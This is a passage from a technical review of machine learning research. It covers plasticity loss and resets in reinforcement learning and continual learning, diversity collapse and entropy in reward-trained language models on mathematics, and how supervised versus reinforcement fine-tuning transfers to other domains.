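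They trace the error to actions the agent has never tried. As in Q-learning, the critic's target is the reward plus a fraction, here 0.99, of its own estimate for the next action. If each reward is at most 1, no true value can exceed 100. But if the critic wrongly gives an untried action a value of 200, its target for the preceding recorded action can reach 199. The optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, can then push the estimates higher. When the researchers kept the policy close to recorded actions during the early updates, the estimates diverged much less.

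Hussing and colleagues then rescaled the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length 1, which let agents begin learning immediately after the heavy early training. With eight updates per step and no resets, these agents did about as well on the standard robot tasks as ordinary SAC did with 32 updates and resets. Resets still improved the modified agents at 32 updates per step, so diverging estimates are probably a major cause but not the only one. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have generally moved from early overfitting to more measurable explanations, such as inactive units and growing weights.

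One recent explanation involves exploration directly. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study PPO in tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. The agent draws each action a from a normal distribution. A network computes the mean μ, and the standard deviation σ sets how much the agent explores. Apart from a term that does not depend on μ, the logarithm of the action's probability density is

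−(a − μ)²/(2σ²).

The slope of this expression with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², which is typically about 1/σ in size, and its curvature has size 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the slope becomes about 10 times as large and the curvature 100 times. A learning rate that was safe before may then be far too high. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the gradients and curvature for the network's weights also grow without limit as σ approaches zero. In their experiments, σ significantly affected how much of its ability to learn the agent lost. An agent that stops exploring may therefore have more difficulty learning even from good data, though the proof covers only PPO with this kind of policy.

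### Two thousand tasks in a row

In reinforcement learning, it is hard to separate an agent's ability to learn from the quality of the data it collects. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, avoided this problem by training a network on a long series of image tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, paired at random, such as cats and houses or stop signs and school buses. For each task, they trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images and tested it on 200 new ones. Between tasks, they kept all the network's weights except those leading to the two outputs, which they set to zero.

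Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a network that could still learn should have been just as accurate on them. In an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

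Plasticity loss can also occur when the task stays the same. A simulated ant trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most of its network's units had become dormant. For supervised learning, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is milder when tasks change gradually, so tests with abrupt switches may exaggerate it.

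Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow replacement of little-used units to ordinary training. A unit's usefulness is a running average of

|output| × (sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights).

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.5 contributes 0.05, while one with an output of 2 and weights that add up to 3 contributes 6. From time to time, the algorithm picks the least useful unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not affect the network's predictions at first. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so the algorithm does not replace it again for a set number of updates. In one network, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

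Continual backpropagation performed best on the ImageNet series. In another test, a network received the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time. With standard training, its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed this deficit.

Continual backpropagation is closer to a real search than SGD noise is, because it tries random new features and keeps the useful ones. Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component. Their results do not quite support this, because weight decay, which is not random, also preserved the network's ability to learn for at least 5,000 tasks in the ImageNet series.

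### Unable to fit, or unable to generalise

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" for two different failures. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as being unable to optimise the training objective as well as a randomly initialised network. Ash and Adams's warm-started networks had no such difficulty, since they fitted the training images perfectly and only did worse on new ones. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the two abilities trainability and generalizability. The main experiments bear on them as follows:

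| Experiment | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Warm starting on CIFAR-10 | Perfect fit, lower accuracy on new images | Generalising |
| Heavy early training of SAC | Wrong values even for recorded actions | Fitting |
| 2,000 ImageNet tasks | Lower accuracy on new images | Either or both |

Dohare and colleagues intended the ImageNet series to show that networks stop learning, but accuracy on new images would also fall if the networks still learned and only generalised worse. Their MNIST experiment tests learning more directly. Each of up to 800 tasks shuffled the pixels differently, and the network saw every image only once. Its accuracy during that single pass rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily, so it was learning new tasks more and more slowly.

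Methods that keep a network trainable may not help it generalise. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) tested such methods on warm-started networks. They made the training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on new data. Varying the training images did improve it, but when both kinds of network were trained on varied images, a warm-started network still did worse than a fresh one.

### Language models

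Early damage to a large language model would be costly because retraining one from scratch is very expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens (word fragments). After each full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss on held-out text fell.

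The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. Larger ones improved at first, and the model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh cycle. If P is the number of parameters, the decline began after roughly

0.000013 × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times as large can therefore train for almost seven times as long before it declines. For a billion parameters, the fitted curve predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This is consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that models of this size fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

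The changes were small, mostly a percent or two. No one has tested the curve directly on models anywhere near the size of today's largest. Three small models also declined when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so abrupt switches cannot be the whole cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single explanation. Dormant units, for instance, became more common in two of the models they examined closely, but not in the one with the worst decline.

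Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the order of the training data. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. At every size, the models that did not start with English ended with a clearly higher loss on English text. Part of this gap may arise because the models that started with English were trained on about twice as much of it, although Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for training to converge.

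Replacing 30% of training batches throughout with English ones, drawn from a small share of the later data, reduced the gap. It also lowered the average loss across English and the first subject. The method gives the network an early sample of what it will need later, while its weights are still easy to change, and does so without disturbing the weights.

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports gains from resets when fine-tuning language models on preferences between answers. The models ranged from 0.6 billion parameters to much larger sizes. The method also changes the training objective, so the gains are not due to resets alone.

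### What a reset costs

A reset throws away learning that the network must then repeat. Nikishin and colleagues note that the temporary drop in performance adds to regret. Ordinary SAC already succeeded at making a simulated cheetah run, so resets only caused brief drops, from which the agent recovered within a few thousand steps. Such drops may be acceptable in simulation but not on a physical robot. Recovery also depends on keeping the replay buffer, since performance suffered badly when the researchers emptied it at each reset.

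Language models usually have too much to relearn after a full reset. In *FIRE* (2026), a fully reset model could not catch up with the original during continued pretraining, even though the original had lost some plasticity. A gentler reinitialisation worked better. According to *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), fully resetting even single neurons can destabilise long training runs. The paper's alternative resets each neuron only partly, depending on how useful that neuron is. This method avoided collapse over 400 million steps with a simulated ant on changing ground.

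*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is worst very early in training and that the drop after each successive reset is smaller. This suggests resetting often at first and less often later.

Resets do not help an agent whose replay buffer holds too little useful experience to learn from. This was the problem for ordinary SAC on a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than random actions. Using their modified critic, the agent learned these tasks well with one update per step and no resets.

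## A language model trained by reward on mathematics problems

A language model searches when it answers a question, because it samples text one token at a time and can take a different route on each attempt. Training it by reward makes the successful routes more probable. On mathematics problems, this greatly improves the model's first answer, but after long training the model often solves fewer problems than it did before training when it gets hundreds of attempts at each. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

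### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks with tests. It often starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to each problem, typically eight, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, and the updated model writes the next batch of answers.

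The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same problem. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, whether or not it affected the result. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero, so the hardest problems provide no learning signal.

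Standard RLVR has no separate rule for exploring. The model finds new solutions only when its own policy happens to produce them.

### Success over many attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for a large k shows how many problems are within the model's reach at all. Training can move the two in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems:

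| | p, first problem | p, second problem | Average Pass@1 | Average Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Researchers call this pattern diversity collapse. How much it matters depends on how the model is used. A high Pass@256 is valuable if a checker can pick out a correct answer from the 256 attempts, as a set of tests can for a program. Someone who reads only one answer cares mainly about Pass@1.

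Pass@k also saturates quickly. One success in eight attempts suggests that p is about 1/8, which gives a Pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 1 − 1.4 × 10^(−15). The single success may have been lucky, but even if p is only 1%, Pass@256 is 92%. Further training on such a problem can therefore raise Pass@1 substantially but Pass@256 very little.

### Better first answers, fewer solvable problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version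 at k = 128.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

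The first 150 steps improved Pass@1 almost equally on both sets. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the model was overfitting in the ordinary sense. Pass@256 fell on both sets, and by more on the new problems.

A model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly at least once, and had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. The programming results had the same pattern, and luck is even less likely to explain them because a program has to pass every test.

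### Why correct answers disappear

Nothing in the training objective requires this narrowing. Every correct answer earns a reward of 1, and every incorrect answer earns 0. If training includes a penalty for divergence from the base model, the exponential formula from the section on shared mathematics multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/α), before rescaling. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and the chance of solving the problem can only rise. With α = 0.1, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 96%. Without the penalty, any policy that is always correct is optimal. A model that reached either optimum would have a higher Pass@k on its training problems for every k, so the narrowing must come from the way training changes the model.

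Sampling is one likely cause. When the model samples eight answers to the one-in-1,000 problem, at least one is correct only 0.8% of the time. Training therefore almost never reinforces the correct answer, while updates for other problems keep changing the weights that produce it. If its probability drops further, the model is even less likely to sample it again, as with the greedy learner that stopped pulling arm B.

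Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe how penalising wrong answers can make this worse. Lowering the probability of a wrong token frees probability for the others. The update raises the score of each remaining token in proportion to the probability it already has. If one alternative has a probability of 70% and another 1%, the first token's score rises 70 times as much, so its lead grows. Their remedy directs the freed probability towards the base model's eight most likely tokens at that point, excluding the wrong one. On worked solutions to 1,000 problems, the base model's most likely token matched the next token 84% of the time, and its eight most likely tokens included it 97% of the time. They report that the method recovers 1.5 to 3.3% of Pass@k compared with standard training and improves Pass@1.

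Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak divergence penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left Pass@1 about the same and made Pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight raised Pass@128 slightly, though not to the base model's level. That run was also shorter, at 220 steps, which may explain some of the improvement.

### The fall of entropy

Diversity collapse usually comes with a fall in entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the average entropy of the next-token distribution while training 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a divergence penalty. Entropy fell steeply at first and then approached zero. The first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy.

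In every run, accuracy R on held-out problems and entropy H closely followed

R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1, so accuracy cannot rise above b − a. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. Accuracy is then 34% at an entropy of 0.6 and 48% at 0.1, and its ceiling is 50%. A model that has reached 0.1 has used up nearly all its room for improvement. Cui and colleagues could therefore predict the end of a run from its beginning.

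Lower entropy goes with higher accuracy along the whole curve. This does not show that adding entropy would raise the maximum accuracy, and Cui and colleagues report that a simple entropy bonus was ineffective.

What matters more is which tokens training reinforces. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out the effect of a single update on entropy:

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
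| Training raises its probability | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Training lowers its probability | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

They prove that these effects would cancel on average if a token's score were unrelated to its probability. Entropy falls because the tokens that a model considers likely also tend to lead to correct answers. Cui and colleagues measured this relationship as a covariance, which stayed mostly positive throughout training. As entropy falls, the model samples fewer rare tokens, so the updates that could raise entropy again become less frequent.

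Both groups intervene on only a small share of tokens. Cui and colleagues restrain the updates that would reduce entropy most. Their methods beat GRPO by 2.0% on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one, according to the methods' *Recipe* page in verl, a software library for this kind of training. Luo and colleagues give extra weight to rare tokens in correct answers whenever entropy drops below a target, and stop when entropy recovers. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, their models were 4 to 8% more accurate than models trained with other methods, including DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. In these experiments, maintaining exploration during training improved performance on new problems.

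However, low entropy does not fully explain diversity collapse. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched that of the base model. Its Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature cannot restore a particular line of reasoning that training has made improbable.

### Training for too long

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most RLVR updates go to problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics base model, for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers per problem in each epoch. Its success rate rose on both training and validation problems until epoch 5. After that, the training rate rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation Pass@1 stayed near 72%. Over the whole run,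 the share of training problems with at least seven of eight answers correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

The cost appeared in Pass@256. These are averages for two harder sets of problems, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Fifteen more epochs gained 0.4 points in Pass@1 and lost 4.6 in Pass@256.

To find out which updates were harmful, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model that each learned only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Learning only from problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Learning only from problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

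Luo and colleagues' table suggests an explanation for this result. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the model has no correct answer to imitate, and the updates can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. This requires an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, gives a nonzero score when all answers fail. When a model keeps failing in the same way, its wrong answers probably consist largely of common tokens, and lowering the probability of common tokens raises entropy. The model then tries other approaches.

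The selection of problems is rough. If the model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its Pass@256 is almost 100%, but there is a 66% chance that eight attempts all fail. The model could therefore already solve many of the "unsolved" problems if given enough attempts. With 32 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to 19%, so more sampling would better identify the truly hard problems.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Chen and colleagues tested it on W-RF, an existing version of RLVR that already reduces the weight of correct answers. They also developed Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much a small rise in p would be expected to improve Pass@k. The slope of Pass@k with respect to p is

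k(1 − p)^(k−1),

and BBG averages this over the values of p that are plausible given the observed successes. For k = 16, the value they used in training, a problem with no success in eight attempts gets about three times the weight of one with a single success. Problems with four or more successes get none. The table gives Pass@1 followed by Pass@256, in per cent:

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
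|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Stopping after five epochs recovered most of the lost Pass@256 on OlympiadBench and about half of it on MinervaMath, but lowered Pass@1 by two to three points. BBG matched or exceeded the base model's Pass@256 on all four sets. Its Pass@1 was 1.4 points lower on OlympiadBench and 1.8 points lower on MinervaMath than with full W-RF training, and 2.5 points lower on OlympiadBench than with GRPO. Chen and colleagues advise against BBG where only a single answer counts.

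They ran each method once, and their figures for W-RF differ by up to about a point between two sets of results, so the smaller differences may be noise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so BBG's ten-point gain there is three problems.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as practised at the time, does not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. In one argument, they compare which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

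They also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p over an answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's own most typical answers. RLVR apparently made the model concentrate on routes it already favoured. This test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

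A third argument comes from distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly outperformed the base model at every k. Distillation gives the model solutions from outside, whereas an RLVR model has to generate a solution itself before it can learn from it. Yue and colleagues think the space of possible texts is too large for this search to get far from what the base model is already likely to write.

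Chen and colleagues reply that a fall in the total can hide gains on individual problems. Their base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems from three benchmarks. After two epochs of standard RLVR, it solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20, it solved 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 problems that the base model had solved.

Many of the gains are weak evidence that the model changed. Even an unchanged model may fail a problem with a very small p 256 times in one test and solve it once in the next. Chen and colleagues chose these problems for having no successes in the first test, so an unchanged model would have solved some of them in the second. If a problem has c successes across both tests and p stayed the same, the chance that all of them fall in the second test is about (1/2)^c, which is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Of the 38 gains at epoch 20, 17 had at least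 two successes and only three had at least five. Of the 152 losses, the base model had solved 91 at least twice and 32 at least five times.

The experiment on problems with no successful attempts is the stronger evidence for new abilities, because the total rose there as well. It suggests that the decline under standard RLVR comes from where the updates go and is not an inevitable effect of training on reward. But the experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

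Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives nearly every text some probability, so in principle it could solve any problem with enough attempts. But a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. If training raises its chance per attempt to 1%, its chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts rises to 92%. Whether that is a new ability or an improvement in an old one depends on how many attempts one considers realistic. Some of the gain in Pass@1 may only reflect better formatting, because Chen and colleagues found that base models lost marks for presenting correct results in the wrong place.

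On present evidence, standard RLVR mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. The model gains a few new abilities early in training, but loses more than it gains if training goes on too long.

### Which uncertainty disappears

A model's entropy can reflect its mistakes as well as its exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work, and it proposes rewarding higher entropy for that reason. But a model is often uncertain when it gives a wrong answer too, so making fewer mistakes will by itself lower its entropy.

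Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these effects. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the entropy of its complete answers is

(entropy of right versus wrong) + p × (entropy among correct answers) + (1 − p) × (entropy among wrong answers).

The entropy among correct answers, if their reasoning is valid, divides further into differences of strategy and differences of wording. Suppose a model is right half the time. Its correct answers use two strategies, each with two wordings, and its wrong answers take 16 forms, all equally likely within their group. Measured in bits, the entropy of n equally likely options is the base-2 logarithm of n, so this model and two possible successors compare as follows:

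| | Right or wrong | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.5 × 2 | 0.5 × 4 | 4.0 |
| Right 95% of the time, both strategies kept | 0.29 | 0.95 × 2 | 0.05 × 4 | 2.4 |
| Right half the time, one strategy and wording left | 1 | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 × 4 | 3.0 |

The first successor has the lowest entropy, although it keeps every strategy and makes far fewer mistakes. The second has higher entropy and is worse in every respect.

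Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by six methods. In all 12 trained models, the average token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. Hard problems could have caused both the errors and the higher entropy, so the researchers also compared correct and wrong answers to the same problems. Wrong answers again had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten.

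Accuracy did not track entropy across methods. With a method called GTPO, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose over training from 49% to 61% for the smaller model and from 36% to 71% for the larger. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' formula, which relates entropy to accuracy within a single run under one method and so cannot be used to rank methods.

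Near-zero entropy still came with less varied solutions and a lower Pass@64. Yu and colleagues measured variety by grouping valid solutions by their central idea and calculating an effective number of strategies, which is 2 for two equally common strategies and about 1.4 if one of the two accounts for 90% of solutions. GTPO kept the smallest share of the base model's effective number, 84% in the smaller model and 86% in the larger, and also had the lowest Pass@64. The effective number fell under every other method too, though by only 0.1% under EP-GRPO in the smaller model. Methods that kept a larger share generally had a higher Pass@64, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only five or six methods per model size.

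With the smaller model, four of the six methods ended with a slightly higher Pass@64 than the base model. Training lasted only one epoch, so this result agrees with Chen and colleagues' view that the damage builds up later. Intervening on entropy also carries risks. One of Cui and colleagues' methods worked well on the larger model until accuracy fell from 61% to almost zero within 400 steps, as the answers grew to the maximum length and no longer gave a final result.

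*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. It also found that confidence matches accuracy less closely in models whose entropy falls more severely.

### Searching among weights

Evolution strategies move the exploration from the answers to the weights. In each step, the algorithm makes a number of copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. Every copy answers the problems and earns an average reward. If ε_i is the noise in copy i and z_i is its reward relative to the other copies, in standard deviations, the weights θ of the original model become

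θ + α × (average of z_i × ε_i),

where α here is a step size. For a single weight, suppose adding 0.01 gives z = 1 and subtracting 0.01 gives z = −1. The average is then 0.01, and the weight moves up. The algorithm needs no gradients and never assigns credit to individual tokens.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared this method with GRPO at equal computing cost, using 32 noisy copies per step against eight answers per problem. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, not all of them mathematical. A fourth model, which had already learned from a stronger one by distillation, trained on harder mathematics and took four mathematics tests. These are the averages in per cent:

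| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pass@1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | Pass@32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | Pass@32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | Pass@1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

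GRPO always gave the higher Pass@1, and evolution strategies always gave the higher Pass@32. Among the models trained on GSM8K, those trained with GRPO scored below the original model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies avoided most of this decline, but the models trained with them also learned less. With Qwen2.5-7B, evolution strategies lowered Pass@1 slightly and left Pass@32 almost unchanged, so they mostly preserved what the model could already do. The distilled model improved on both measures under both methods, so GRPO does not always cause diversity collapse, at least up to 32 attempts.

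Ba and colleagues give a mathematical reason why noisy copies should help. If two copies have a 10% and a 50% chance of solving a problem, and each tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. If a single model with the average chance of 30% tries twice, its chance of succeeding at least once is 51%. Variety among the copies can therefore only help the group. But training ends with one model, and their proof that this model keeps the advantage requires further assumptions about how well the update transfers the copies' gains to it.

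They also ran the two methods one after the other, with half the training steps for each. On the distilled model, evolution strategies followed by GRPO gave a Pass@1 of 52.3%, close to that of GRPO alone, and a Pass@32 of 79.2%, higher than that of either method alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, the same order gave a Pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than that of GRPO alone and two percentage points below that of the untrained model.

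## Language models trained in one domain and tested in others

Training a language model on mathematics can change how well it writes code, follows instructions or answers everyday questions. One hypothesis is that whether these other abilities improve or worsen depends on how much the model explores during training. Supervised fine-tuning exploits a fixed set of examples, so it should narrow the model's range of abilities. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on the model's own varied answers, so it should preserve that range and transfer better. Several comparisons from 2025 support this prediction, but later ones show that the outcome also depends on the model, the tests and the order of training. The advantage of RL may come less from exploring than from staying close to the original model.

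### The same task under new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, a six and two fours therefore add up to 24 in training but 27 in the test, where the model needs an expression such as 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In the navigation task, the model follows written instructions through city streets. It learns to give its turns as compass directions such as "northeast", but the test requires relative directions such as "slightly right".

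Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, enough SFT to answer in the right format. They then spent equal amounts of computing on further SFT or on RL, in which a program checked each answer and the model could try again after a mistake. They also tested changes of appearance, training on black cards or New York streets and testing on red cards or other cities. These are the results under the changed conditions, in per cent:

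| Change at test time | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New kind of directions, text (correct steps) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New kind of directions, images (correct steps) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Every score rose after RL and fell after SFT. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the SFT model kept giving compass directions when they were no longer valid, so it may have lost flexibility more than spatial skill. Under the new card values, RL's gains were small, and the RL model still failed about 85% of the time.

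The success of RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT in the card game, every RL run failed because the model's long, rambling answers gave the program nothing to reward. When they started from a model that had received too much SFT, RL could not restore its performance under the new rule.

### Mathematics training and other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between domains. They compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained by RL carried their mathematical gains over to other tasks better than those trained by SFT. Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base by both methods on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. In SFT, the model imitated worked solutions from the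 larger Qwen3-32B that had reached the correct answer. In RL, it earned a reward for each correct answer of its own. The table gives the average of four tests in each group, in per cent:

| Tests | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and invented facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

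Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helped with other reasoning tasks but halved the average score on non-reasoning tasks, partly because the model had learned to deliberate about everything. For a request to write a resignation email, SFT changed the ranking of 158 tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", while reinforcement learning changed only 14.

Some of the loss probably comes from the form of the model's answers. In HaluEval, one of the tests in the last group, the model judges whether a text contains invented information. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, but the SFT model scored 2.3%, so it must usually have failed to give a usable answer. This failure matters to users, but it does not show that the model lost the underlying ability.

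*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in five skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. RL kept the models' skills fairly even. SFT strengthened one or two skills, often calculation or error-spotting, and pushed others below the level of the original model. With either method, training on mathematics did little for tasks that need no reasoning. This result is less favourable to RL than those in the table above.

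### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point. They measure this distance by the KL divergence between the trained model and the original on the new task. Many policies can solve the same task, and RL tends to find one close to the original.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in form A 45% of the time, correctly in form B 5% of the time, and wrongly the other 50% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in their old proportions, the model is always right and its divergence from the original is ln 2, or 0.69. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher that always writes B, it is also always right, but the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0. RL can reinforce only what the model samples, and the model samples A nine times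 as often as B.

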